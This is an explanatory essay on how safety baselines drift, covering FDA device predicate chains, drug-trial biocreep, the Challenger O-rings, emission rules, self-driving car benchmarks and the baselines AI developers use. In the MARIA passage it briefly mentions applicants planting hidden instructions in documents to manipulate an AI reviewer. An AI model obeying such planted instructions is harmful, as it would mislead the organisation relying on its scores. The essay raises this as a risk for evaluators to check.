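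The comparison failed in two ways. *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013), published by RAPS, a society of regulatory specialists, describes how the FDA matched the implant's features to earlier devices one by one. Each feature resembled something already on the market, but no earlier hip had combined them. Ardaugh and colleagues call this a "split predicate". The implant's ball was also larger than those in the earlier devices, and the FDA now reports that metal-on-metal hips with balls of 36 mm or more have needed more revisions than those with smaller balls.

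The chain of equivalence claims began with three metal-on-metal hips from before 1976, the McKee-Farrar, the Ring and the Sivash. All three had gone out of use long before 2008 because patients needed revision surgery much more often than with other hips. Under GAMAB, service records like these would have ruled them out as references. American law excludes a predicate only if the FDA has removed it from the market or a court has found it adulterated or misbranded, so manufacturers can still cite a bad device that its maker withdrew voluntarily.

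The ASR XL therefore shows how a chain of comparisons can preserve a low standard and add a new danger at the end, even though each comparison appears to support the device's safety. It is not an example of slow decline by 5% at a time.

### Do flaws pass down the chain?

One faulty hip implant could be an exception, but *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia and colleagues, 2023) examined all 156 devices from the 510(k) route that were subject to a Class I recall between 2017 and 2021. Class I is the FDA's most serious kind of recall, for devices with a high probability of causing serious harm or death. Of the 127 devices whose predicates could be identified, 56 (44%) had relied on a predicate with a Class I recall of its own. Devices based on recalled predicates were 6.4 times as likely as matched controls to have a Class I recall later (95% confidence interval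 3.6 to 11.4).

Even the low end of that interval is a large difference, but it doesn't prove that the devices inherited their flaws. Some kinds of device, such as ventilators, are more likely to kill someone when they fail, so a manufacturer might recall a predicate and its descendant for unrelated faults. Matching reduces this problem but may not remove it. In a statement to The Hill, the FDA said it takes steps, which can include refusing clearance, to keep a device off the market if it relies on a recalled predicate and the root cause of the recall hasn't been adequately fixed.

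Zargar and Carr (2018), in *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes*, traced the ancestry of the surgical meshes that the FDA cleared through the 510(k) route from 2013 to 2015. Of the 77 meshes, 74 named their predicates. The typical mesh cited one direct predicate but had 33 ancestors over about seven generations. Across all the meshes, three ancestors had been recalled for design or material flaws that caused serious harm, and 12 of the 74 meshes descended from at least one of them.

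If each of seven steps raised risk by 5%, the total increase would be 41%. But Zargar and Carr counted links and did not measure whether each mesh was worse than the last, so their results show only that a flaw could have spread widely. They also found that the direct predicates were on average about 4.5 years older than the new meshes, while the three recalled meshes had been on sale for three to five years before their recalls. A manufacturer can therefore bring out a new generation before anyone discovers a flaw in the previous one.

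The evidence doesn't support banning old predicates as a remedy. In *Association between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices*, Everhart, Sen and colleagues (2023) tested which features of a predicate are associated with later recalls. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, reports that devices whose predicates had three or more ongoing recalls were 81% more likely than average to be recalled themselves, whereas devices with older predicates were less likely to be recalled. When a predicate has been on the market for twenty years, its faults have had time to emerge.

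Clinical trials before approval don't catch everything either. In *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (2021), Dubin, Simon and colleagues reviewed 28,556 devices. They found that devices with full premarket approval, the stricter route for high-risk devices, had 2.7 times the hazard of recall of 510(k) devices and 7.3 times the hazard of a high-risk recall. Devices with premarket approval are more dangerous to begin with, so the figures can't show that comparison with a predicate is the better test. Redberg, who helped trace the hip's ancestry, wants randomised trials for high-risk devices. She pointed out in UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013) that even premarket approval doesn't always involve one.

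### The FDA's current position

The FDA has proposed better choices of predicate rather than an end to the comparison. In its 2023 draft, it recommends that manufacturers look for a predicate that:

- reached the market on the basis of well-established test methods
- continues to perform safely in use, according to databases of injuries and malfunctions
- has no unresolved safety problem in its design or use
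- has never had a design-related recall

For example, if the injury reports for an infusion pump include frequent battery failures that seriously hurt people, the manufacturer of a new pump should cite a different pump as the predicate. If no better predicate exists, the manufacturer should explain how the new device deals with the known problem.

The FDA once considered publishing a list of devices that relied on predicates more than ten years old. It decided against this after public comments, partly because an old implant may have a long record of safe use. For software, the FDA sees more reason to prefer a recent predicate, because it may be better protected against cyberattacks.

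The four practices would address much of what went wrong with the ASR XL's ancestors, but they are only recommendations, and the draft leaves the law unchanged. The FDA has also been slow to finish it. The device centre's work plan, *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, still lists the draft as "Under Construction", meaning that the centre intends to develop it as resources permit. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the leading priorities for fiscal 2027 concern AI-enabled devices and surgical robots. The FDA acted more decisively on metal-on-metal hips in 2016, when it began to require full premarket approval for them.

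### Why drug trials may drift less

Drug researchers call this kind of decline "biocreep", and writers on AI developers speak of "risk creep". A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new treatment is no more than a set margin worse than the standard one. Doctors may accept a small loss of effectiveness if the new drug is cheaper or has fewer side effects. Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, describe biocreep as a cycle in which a slightly inferior treatment becomes the comparator for the next generation of trials.

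In an invented example, the standard drug cures 80% of patients and a placebo 60%, so the drug's effect is 20 percentage points. Regulators typically want a new drug to preserve at least half of that effect, which gives a margin of 10 points. If a drug that cures 70% passes and becomes the standard, and researchers keep the same margin, the next drug could pass while curing only 60%, no better than a placebo.

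A series of drugs that each lose the full margin is unlikely to be accepted, because researchers normally accept a drug only if its trial makes a loss that large very improbable. With a margin of 10 points, a drug exactly 10 points worse than the one before would pass only 2.5% of the time, and three such drugs in a row would pass about once in 64,000 attempts. Drugs with smaller losses pass more often. In a trial large enough to pass an equally good drug 90% of the time, a drug that loses half the margin passes about 37% of the time, and three in a row pass about 5% of the time.

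The biostatisticians Scott Emerson and Sarah Everson-Stewart simulated such sequences in *Bio-creep in non-inferiority clinical trials* (2010). They varied how effective the new drugs tended to be, which drug served as the comparator, and how the analysis handled uncertainty about the comparator's effect. Biocreep was rare, except when the comparator's effect changed from one trial to the next, violating what statisticians call the "constancy" assumption.

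Constancy can fail when bacteria become resistant to the standard antibiotic. Suppose 62% of patients now recover on that drug, down from 80%, and 60% would recover with no treatment. A new drug that does nothing would be only 2 points worse than the standard drug and would probably pass. The trial compares the two drugs correctly, but the researchers have assumed that the standard drug still works as well as it once did.

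How well simulations apply also depends on how people run real trials. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if 10% of participants switch to the other treatment, a drug at the edge of the margin may pass 8–10% of the time rather than 2.5%, because switching makes the two groups more alike. At a 10% pass rate, three such drugs in a row would pass once in 1,000 attempts. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, a study of registered and published trials, warns that researchers may also choose wide margins to avoid the time and expense of very large trials.

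Drug trials have an important advantage over device comparisons because their chain of comparisons usually begins with a treatment that beat a placebo, whereas the chains for surgical meshes go back to products that nobody had to test for safety or effectiveness. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* argues that showing two unproven treatments are equivalent usually adds little to knowledge.

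### Challenger's damaged seals

A standard can also slip while the product stays the same. The sociologist Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) describes how this happened at NASA before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986.

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of the shuttle's booster rockets. The designers intended hot gas never to damage the rings, but on the second shuttle flight, in 1981, gas eroded one of them. Engineers at NASA and at the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, tested how much damage a ring could take and concluded that the joint still had an ample margin, partly because a second ring stood behind the first. When later flights came back with more damage, the engineers compared it with their tests and with the flights that had returned safely, rather than with the original standard of no damage.

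Vaughan called this the "normalisation of deviance". In her account, people mostly followed NASA's procedures, and each decision looked reasonable given the ones before it. She rejected the common view that managers had knowingly broken the rules to keep to the launch schedule. If she is right, stricter enforcement of the same procedures would not have helped much.

On one flight, gas had eroded a ring to a third of the depth at which it would fail, and NASA described this as a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission on the accident, objected that the rings were not supposed to erode at all, so the erosion was a sign that something was wrong rather than a measure of safety. The record was also short. By the 3/T rule of thumb, 24 flights without a disaster are compatible with a risk of about one in eight per flight.

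On the evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the temperature reached 53°F (12°C), that of the coldest earlier launch, when hot gas had leaked badly past the rings. NASA managers challenged the recommendation, noting that gas had also leaked on a warm day, and Thiokol's management withdrew it. The air was about 36°F (2°C) at launch. A joint failed, and all seven astronauts died. The engineers had also reasoned from past flights, but they treated those flights as evidence only for similar conditions. EU law requires the same of a reference system on the railways.

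### Keeping the original comparator

The simplest remedy is to compare every new product with the original one:

r_n ≤ 1.05 × b, for every n

The twelfth pump may then be up to 5% worse than the first, rather than 80%. But manufacturers may no longer make the original product, and doctors can't ethically give patients an obsolete drug just to provide a comparison. Researchers can use old data instead. For migraine drugs, *A victim of its own progress* recommends basing margins at least partly on the comparator's original placebo-controlled trials. This stops losses from accumulating unnoticed, but it depends on constancy, the assumption that caused problems in the simulations.

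In some cases a single trial can replace a chain of comparisons. Doctors who want to shorten a course of antibiotics might test 12 days against 14, then 10 against 12, losing a little effectiveness each time. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* describes a trial that tests all the durations at once and estimates how the cure rate changes with length. This works when researchers can vary the quantity at will, but manufacturers can't use it to compare current pumps with ones they haven't invented yet.

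A fixed comparator also doesn't protect later improvements. If the sixth pump gives only 2 wrong doses per million hours, the seventh would still be allowed to give 4.2. Regulators could prevent this by combining the fixed limit with one based on recent performance, as they could for the rail targets, but they would then sometimes reject a product that is safer than the original.

### Limits set by the best performers

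Some regulators keep standards from slipping by using the best current performers as the baseline. In industries with 30 or more plants, the US Clean Air Act requires limits on toxic pollutants from existing plants to be at least as strict as the average achieved by the best-performing 12%. New plants must at least match the best-controlled similar plant. The Environmental Protection Agency can't relax these minimums to reduce costs, but it does consider cost when deciding whether to set stricter limits.

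In an industry of 100 plants, the average of the best 12 becomes the limit. The other 88 and some of the 12 have to improve. If a poor plant becomes worse, the limit stays where it is, whereas a limit set by the worst record could loosen.

The costs can be high, and some plants may close. A brick kiln may also have low emissions because its local clay is unusually clean, an advantage its competitors can't copy by installing a filter.

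Accidents bring a further problem, because a low count may reflect luck rather than good performance. Suppose 100 equally safe railways each average 5 serious accidents a year. By chance, the best 12 in any one year will average only about 1.6. If that became the limit, each railway would have about a 4% chance of meeting it the next year, even though none had become more dangerous. Regulators can measure emissions often enough to reduce this problem, and the EPA adds an allowance for normal variation. For rare accidents, regulators would need many years of data or would have to compare precautions instead.

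Japan's Top Runner programme, which began in the late 1990s, applies a similar idea to energy efficiency. Officials find the most efficient model on the market in each product category, allow for expected technical progress, and set a target that all manufacturers must meet some years later. The efficiency of air conditioners improved by about two-thirds between 1997 and 2004, slightly more than the programme required, although some of that improvement would have happened without it.

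Top Runner's standard applies to the average efficiency of the products each manufacturer sells, so an inefficient model can stay on sale if efficient ones make up for it. Averaging keeps costs down, and it does no harm for electricity, because a kilowatt-hour saved in one home offsets one wasted in another. It would be harder to defend for safety, because the buyer of a dangerous heater is no safer when her neighbour has a safe one.

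### Rates that must fall as traffic grows

A limit can also tighten automatically with use. To keep the number of accidents level while exposure grows by a fraction g each year, the permitted rate after t years has to be:

r_t = r_0 / (1 + g)^t

If traffic grows by 5% a year, the accident rate must fall by 44% in twelve years to keep the number of accidents constant. If the rate stayed the same, there would be 80% more accidents, the same increase as twelve successive 5% rises in the accident rate would cause with constant traffic. In its strategy for the years after 2000, Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic, aimed to keep the number of accidents and serious incidents caused by air traffic management from rising as traffic grew.

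Such a rule suits a body responsible for a whole system better than it suits one company. If an airline doubles its traffic by taking passengers from a rival, the total number of flights may stay the same, yet a limit on the airline's own accidents would require it to halve its accident rate. A new airline would have no past accident count on which to base a limit.

### When improvement tightens the target

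A limit that follows a company's own best results can discourage it from improving. The economist Martin Weitzman analysed this "ratchet effect" in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (1980). Soviet planners often raised a factory's target after a good year, so managers had reason to avoid doing too well. Former Soviet managers described this to Joseph Berliner when he interviewed them in the 1950s.

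Suppose a railway gains 1 million francs for each accident below its limit, perhaps through lower insurance premiums, and it finds a way to prevent one accident this year. If the regulator then lowers next year's limit by one, the railway will receive 1 million francs less next year for the same performance. At a discount rate of 10%, that loss is worth about 909,000 francs today. Preventing the accident therefore brings a net gain of only 91,000 francs, so the railway would not spend 200,000 francs on it, although the immediate reward is five times that amount.

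If the regulator carries only a share λ of each improvement into the next limit, the net value of an immediate reward v is:

v / (1 + λ/d)

where d is the discount rate. With λ = 0.5 and d = 0.1, the railway would spend up to about 167,000 francs. With λ = 0, when the limit doesn't respond to its results at all, it would spend up to the full million.

Companies rarely receive a bonus for beating a safety limit, but they still benefit from being well below it, because the margin lets them use cheaper parts later. If each model is compared with the one before, a manufacturer that could halve a pump's error rate might therefore spread the improvement over several models. It is hard to know how often companies do this with safety, since they have no reason to announce it. Lawsuits and customers who can recognise a safer product give companies reasons to make the full improvement sooner.

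Regulators can weaken the ratchet by fixing limits for several years at a time, though an undemanding limit then lasts longer too. They can also base each company's limit on other companies' results. The Clean Air Act uses the average of the best 12% of plants, and one plant among hundreds has little influence on that average. Under Top Runner, the company with the best model may even gain, because its rivals have to catch up. If a market has only three or four companies, however, all of them might prefer to hold back improvements.

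### Exemptions for existing plants

Stricter limits often apply only to new products, because it costs less to design safety in than to add it later. This gives owners a reason to keep old equipment running. The Clean Air Act of 1970 set national emission standards for new and substantially modified power plants but left most existing ones to the states. Randy Nelson, Tom Tietenberg and Michael Donihue estimated in 1993 that such differences in regulation had raised the average age of American utilities' generating equipment by about three years. They found no clear increase in emissions as a result.

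A stricter limit for new plants can do more harm than a looser one if it delays replacement long enough. Suppose an old plant causes 10 injuries a year and its owner would replace it now with one that causes 5. Over 40 years, the new plant would cause 200 injuries. A stricter limit would allow only 4 injuries a year, but a plant that meets it costs so much that the owner waits ten years to replace the old one. The 40-year total is then 10 × 10 + 30 × 4 = 220 injuries. The stricter limit reduces injuries only if the delay is shorter than about six years and eight months.

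Unlike an exempt power plant, which eventually wears out, an exempt medical device can pass on its standard through the devices that cite it. Mersilene, a surgical mesh from before 1976, has 183 descendants in Zargar and Carr's data. Congress intended even high-risk devices to be able to use the 510(k) route, but only temporarily, and in 1990 it told the FDA to schedule the end of this arrangement. Ardaugh and colleagues found that 19 types of high-risk device could still use the route in December 2012.

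A firm end date would have prevented much of this delay. Under the Clean Air Act's rules on toxic pollutants, existing plants generally have up to three years to meet a new standard. Owners have to pay for the changes or close the plant, so the old level of risk can't continue for as long as the equipment lasts.

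## Is human performance the right baseline when AI takes over a human task?

Human performance is a reasonable minimum for an AI system that takes over a human task, because a human would otherwise go on doing it. But average human performance can be a lenient standard. Drunk and reckless drivers cause many road deaths, so a self-driving car could beat the average and still be more dangerous than a careful driver. The American robotaxi company Waymo has strong evidence that its cars are in fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but not yet strong evidence that they prevent deaths. For many other tasks, nobody has recorded how often humans make mistakes.

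### What the law asks of self-driving cars

In 2017, an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport ministry proposed that regulators license automated driving only if it promised less harm than human driving. The commission called this a "positive balance of risks". The baseline is all human driving, good and bad, and the commission did not quantify it.

Section 2 of Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, *Statement of safety principles*, requires the transport secretary to write principles that aim for safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a barristers' overview, quotes a second aim, that the vehicles make road safety in Great Britain better than it would otherwise be.

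A car can meet one of these aims and miss the other. Suppose the average driver has 2 injury crashes per million miles and a careful driver has 1. A self-driving car with a rate of 1.5 would make the roads safer if it replaced average drivers, but it would still crash more often than the careful driver. A car with a rate of 0.9 would be safer than the careful driver, but if most of its passengers would otherwise have taken the bus, the extra traffic could lead to more injuries than before.

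The British principles are still a draft. The government opened a consultation on them, *Automated vehicles* (2026), in June 2026, and its *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* gives the second half of 2027 as the target for secondary legislation.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) treats an automated vehicle's risk as unreasonable if it is higher overall than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. A footnote adds that 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation "could be considered" as a criterion for bringing a vehicle to market. At an average of 30 miles per hour, this is 0.33 deaths per 100 million miles. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American rate at 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014, about three to four times the EU figure. But because the EU criterion is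 per hour, a shuttle that averages 10 miles per hour could meet it while causing three times as many deaths per mile as a car that averages 30.

The footnote is an example, not a legal limit. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024) explains that manufacturers choose their own metric, acceptance criterion and comparable service, such as taxis for a robotaxi or buses for a shuttle. They must justify these choices to the approval authority. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) objected to this arrangement in the draft rules because it thinks regulators should set the acceptable level of safety.

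For some manoeuvres, the EU asks for more than any human could do. When another vehicle cuts in, a self-driving car with seated, belted passengers must avoid a crash if the time to collision is above:

TTC = v / (2β) + ρ + τ/2

Here v is the closing speed, β is the car's braking deceleration (6 m/s²), ρ is the time it needs to start braking (0.1 seconds) and τ is the time it takes to reach full braking (0.3 seconds). At a closing speed of 60 km/h, the threshold is 1.64 seconds. A human who took one second to react would need 2.54 seconds. The rule applies only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in.

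In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a system must match or exceed a competent human driver. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's overview, describes two versions of the rules. One binds the countries that apply it, such as Japan and the members of the EU, while the other is a template that the United States, China and Canada can choose to adopt.

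The UN rules don't specify how competent the "competent and careful driver" is. Session reports in UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) explain that the rules rely less on pass/fail tests than on monitoring and on a "safety case", the manufacturer's documented argument that its system is safe. A proposed change to UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would let manufacturers define the competent and careful driver using data on real drivers, a description of good driving behaviour, or both. Two companies could therefore both claim to match this driver while defining it differently.

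### What Waymo's record shows

In a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared the company's cars with human drivers. The paper covers 56.7 million miles that the cars drove with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, up to January 2025.

| Type of crash | Reduction compared with human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
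|---|---|---|
| Collisions between vehicles at intersections, with any reported injury | 96% | 87–99% |
| Collisions between vehicles at intersections, with an airbag deployed | 91% | 76–98% |
| All crashes with a suspected serious injury or a death | 85% | 39–99% |

The researchers divided the crashes into eleven types. Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists or a single vehicle also fell significantly, and no type rose significantly. The interval for serious injuries is wide because Waymo had very few such crashes, but even its low end would be a large improvement.

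These results depend on a fair human benchmark. Kusano and colleagues compared Waymo's crashes with human crashes matched by vehicle type, road type and location. Without this matching, they would have compared cars on city streets with a national average that includes lorries and rural highways.

The researchers also counted crashed vehicles rather than crashes. Suppose human drivers cover 100 million miles and have 100 collisions, each between two cars. That is 1 crash per million miles but 2 crashed vehicles. When a Waymo hits a human-driven car, only one of the two vehicles is a Waymo. If the researchers had compared Waymo's crashed vehicles with the human crash rate, they would have made Waymo look twice as dangerous as it was.

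Comparing Waymo with human drivers is also difficult because Waymo must report even minor crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), whereas many people never tell the police about theirs. NHTSA has estimated that about 32% of injury crashes go unreported. To correct for this, researchers divide the human rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) notes that an earlier Waymo study of 7.1 million miles corrected for underreporting and found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported ones. If the correction raised that study's injury benchmark by 47%, the reduction in injury crashes would still be 71% without it.

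Insurance claims support the same conclusion and don't depend on police reports. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. The reductions were 86% and 90% when the comparison was limited to drivers of new cars with modern safety features, so the age of the human drivers' cars explains little of the difference. But Waymo employees helped write the study that reported these figures too.

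Outside researchers can partly check Waymo's results without its mileage data. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for all companies that report to NHTSA. If one type of crash falls by a larger percentage than total crashes, its share must fall. Suppose human drivers have 100 injury crashes, 40 of them at intersections. If the total falls by 80% and intersection crashes fall by 96%, their share drops from 40% to 8%. The paper finds that the mix is consistent with Waymo's results. This is useful corroboration, but it can't confirm the overall crash rate, because a company with twice as many crashes of every type would have the same mix.

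### How many miles would prove that fewer people die?

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so researchers need far more driving to compare them. The 3/T rule of thumb for hours without a failure works for miles too. If deaths happen independently at a constant rate r per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is e^(−rn), and the rule comes from setting this chance to 5%:

r = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

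*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND, estimates how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show how their safety compares with that of human drivers. Americans then had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, so a self-driving fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Showing that the cars were 20% safer than human drivers would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years with the same fleet.

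If anyone does die, the company needs more miles to reach the same conclusion.

| Deaths so far | 95% upper limit on the rate | Miles needed to show at most 1.09 deaths per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 / n | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.7 / n | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.3 / n | 578 million |

Waymo passed 200 million miles in February 2026. At the American average, human drivers would cause two or three deaths over that distance. Even with no deaths, the statistical upper limit on Waymo's death rate would be 1.5 per 100 million miles, which is above the human rate.

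Waymo's cars have been in at least one fatal crash. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. A driver in the Waymo's position could have done little to prevent this. The crash still belongs in a comparison of crashed vehicles, because the human benchmark also includes drivers who were not at fault.

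Waymo's cars cause fewer serious injuries, so they probably cause fewer deaths too, but the injury data can't establish how many fewer. Fatal crashes often happen at high speed, and Waymo's early record comes mostly from city streets. The software also keeps changing. If a company drives 10 million miles between updates without a death, that version's record alone shows only that its rate is below 30 deaths per 100 million miles, which is more than 20 times the human average. Miles driven on earlier versions are useful evidence only if the update hasn't introduced a serious new fault. Such a fault could also affect every car at once. The deaths would then not be independent, and the 3/n rule would be too optimistic.

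A company would need to drive 30 million hours without a death, or 900 million miles at 30 miles per hour, to prove from driving data alone that it met the EU's indicative figure. Ciuffo and colleagues therefore describe simulations as another acceptable form of evidence. Simulations can cover rare situations quickly, but their accuracy depends on assumptions about how often those situations occur and how people behave in them.

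### Which human should the car beat?

About 30% of American road deaths happen in crashes that involve a driver over the legal alcohol limit. Suppose these drivers account for 1% of all miles. Everyone else then has a death rate of 0.70 / 0.99, or about 71% of the average. A self-driving car that was 20% safer than the average driver would still be more dangerous than the average sober driver.

Ciuffo and colleagues point out that accident totals don't separate careful drivers from the rest, and that people in fatal crashes are not typical of careful drivers. They suggest that manufacturers compensate by setting themselves a stricter target.

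A self-driving car doesn't always replace a careful, sober driver. A robotaxi outside a bar at 2 a.m. may replace a drunk driver or a taxi. Chen and Shladover (2024) compared driverless cars in San Francisco with Uber drivers, which is closer to the choice a robotaxi passenger faces.

A regulator deciding whether to allow a self-driving service should ask how people would otherwise travel. A careful driver deciding whether to let her car drive itself should compare it with her own driving. If her risk is half the average, a car that only matches the average would double it. Comparing the car with the average driver is still useful for judging whether the roads as a whole would become safer.

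The human baseline will also change as ordinary cars improve. A person whose car brakes automatically is safer than the same person in an older model. EU rules require manufacturers to consider the state of the art where data are available. This could prevent a company from comparing its latest robotaxi with cars that lack safety features buyers now expect.

### Who is harmed by the new errors?

Total harm can fall even as the risk rises for some people. In an invented example, human drivers in a city cause 100 deaths a year, 60 inside cars and 40 among pedestrians. Self-driving cars would cause 20 deaths inside cars and 50 among pedestrians. The total would fall to 70, so the cars would have a positive balance of risks, but pedestrian deaths would rise by a quarter. Pedestrians would bear this added risk without getting the convenience of the cars or having agreed to the change.

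Germany's ethics commission partly anticipated this when it held that the people who create traffic risks must not sacrifice those who are not involved. A regulator could make this rule more precise by comparing risks separately for passengers, pedestrians and cyclists. Waymo's results are reassuring here, since injuries to both pedestrians and cyclists fell.

Self-driving cars can also make mistakes that people rarely make. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Most human drivers would have known that someone was under the car. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month.

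One such crash is weak evidence of Cruise's overall rate, and the comparison with human drivers would count it as just one injury crash. But it exposed a fault that Cruise could correct in every car, and that might have injured more people if nobody had investigated it. Regulators therefore need to investigate unusual failures even when the overall rate is good.

### Do people demand more than parity?

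Many people want self-driving cars to be much safer than human drivers. Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu surveyed people in China for *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019) and concluded that the cars would have to be four to five times as safe. In the notation r_new ≤ k·b + m, with m = 0, this means a k of 0.20 to 0.25. Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan found in 2021 that this is partly due to overconfidence. People think they drive better than average, so they expect a car that is only as safe as the average driver to be less safe than they are.

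Some drivers who think they are safer than average are right, and they have good reason to want a self-driving car to be safer than the average driver. Pedestrians can also fairly object to a new risk that they didn't choose. But drivers' overconfidence is a poor basis for a safety limit.

A strict limit can also lead to more deaths. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year. Suppose self-driving cars could take over a tenth of all driving, which accounts for about 4,000 of these deaths. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, they would save 800 lives a year, so waiting five years for a better car would lead to 4,000 more deaths. Kalra and David Groves made this argument in RAND's *The Enemy of Good* (2017). In most of the futures they modelled, releasing slightly safer cars early saved more lives than waiting for nearly perfect ones.

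The case for waiting is stronger if early crashes cause a backlash. Suppose a car that is 80% safer and would save 3,200 lives a year will be ready in five years, but releasing the weaker car now would delay it by two more. Over those seven years, early release would save 7 × 800 = 5,600 lives, while waiting would save 2 × 3,200 = 6,400. Without the delay, early release would clearly save more lives. The disagreement is partly about how the public would react, which no one can predict from crash statistics.

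### What if nobody knows the human error rate?

A car crash leaves damage that people can count, but many mistakes at work leave no such evidence. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MARIA*, propose a way to compare an AI system with the process it replaces when nobody knows how often either is wrong. They describe four reasons why the correct answers may be missing:

- Nobody can know them. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody can observe what he would have done on bail.
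- They arrive too late, as when a supplier's fraud comes to light years after a company approved it.
- They cost too much, for instance if three experts had to spend five hours on every paper.
- Organisations don't collect or disclose them, perhaps because they don't want to track their reviewers' mistakes.

MARIA writes the AI system's marginal risk as:

ΔR = R_new − R_baseline

R covers several kinds of risk, including safety, fairness, privacy and security. Evaluators can't measure R directly, so they use three kinds of indirect measure. They test predictability by repeating or rewording a task and checking whether the answers change. They measure capability with benchmarks, speed and agreement with human reviewers. They can also make the two systems compete, for example by having each try to persuade the other. The new system "dominates" if it is no worse on any chosen dimension and better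 on at least one. If the results conflict, evaluators should call the systems incomparable.

Chen and colleagues tried the first two kinds of test on an organisation that reviews written applications. Two people score each application from 1 to 5, and a third steps in if their weighted scores differ by more than a set amount, such as one point. The organisation wanted to replace one reviewer with an AI system. The AI gave stable scores, though it was slightly more sensitive to rewording than the human reviewers were. It agreed with them less than they agreed with each other, and its scores may have favoured large suppliers. It was faster, but applicants might manipulate it with hidden instructions in their documents.

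The study reports these findings without figures, and they don't show which reviewer was right. A reviewer who gives every application a 3 is perfectly predictable, but the scores are useless for judging the applications. If the human reviewers share a bias, an AI system without it will agree with them less and look worse. Success in a persuasion contest is also doubtful evidence of safety, since a system can be persuasive and wrong.

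MARIA also assumes that the human process carries a tolerable risk and that the AI system adds no new kind of risk that would overwhelm existing safeguards. Hidden instructions are a new kind of risk, and a test with reworded applications might never reveal them, so an evaluator would have to look for them separately.

Disagreements can still reveal a good deal. Suppose a human and an AI system each accept or reject the same 1,000 applications and disagree on 120. On the other 880, they are either both right or both wrong, so those cases add the same number of errors to each. The whole difference between them comes from the 120:

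ΔR = (a − h) / 1,000

Here a is the number of disagreements in which the AI system was wrong, h is the number in which the human was wrong, and R is the error rate. Before experts check the disagreements, the AI system could be making up to 120 more or 120 fewer errors than the human. If the experts find that the AI system was wrong in 40 cases and the human in 80, the system makes 40 fewer errors per 1,000 applications than the human. This calculation doesn't require knowing how many errors the two share.

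Chen and colleagues advise organisations to save expert checks for critical or high-risk disagreements. This is a sensible way to find serious mistakes, but those cases may not be typical. To estimate the overall difference, an organisation should also check a random sample of the rest. The method can't help with bail, where experts don't know the right answer either. It also works only while human reviewers are deciding the same cases as the AI system, so an organisation should make the comparison before it replaces them.

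## Which baselines do AI developers and AI rules use?

AI developers and regulators use at least seven baselines, sometimes several in one policy. Some developers compare a new model with a world without advanced AI, and others compare it with the models people can already use. At least six companies have policies that explicitly or implicitly take competitors' models into account, which could let them relax their own safeguards when a rival's are weaker. No developer or law seems to have adopted an explicit worst-record rule, but these policies can have a similar effect.

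Most leading developers publish a safety framework that lists the dangerous capabilities they test for, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards a model needs once it has them. When a model crosses a capability threshold, the company must strengthen its safeguards before releasing the model, and sometimes before developing it further. Crossing the threshold is not a failure, unlike exceeding a limit on railway deaths.

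| Baseline | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| A world without advanced AI | Google DeepMind's cyber threshold, Anthropic's threshold for novel biological weapons, California's definition of catastrophic risk |
| Models and tools already available | Microsoft's and Meta's frameworks |
| A competitor's safeguards | OpenAI's framework, Anthropic's policy until February 2026 |
| The company's own earlier models | The EU's code of practice |
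| A fixed number | xAI's limit on dishonest answers |
| The past rate of AI progress | Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research |
| Human ability | OpenAI's proposal of November 2026 |

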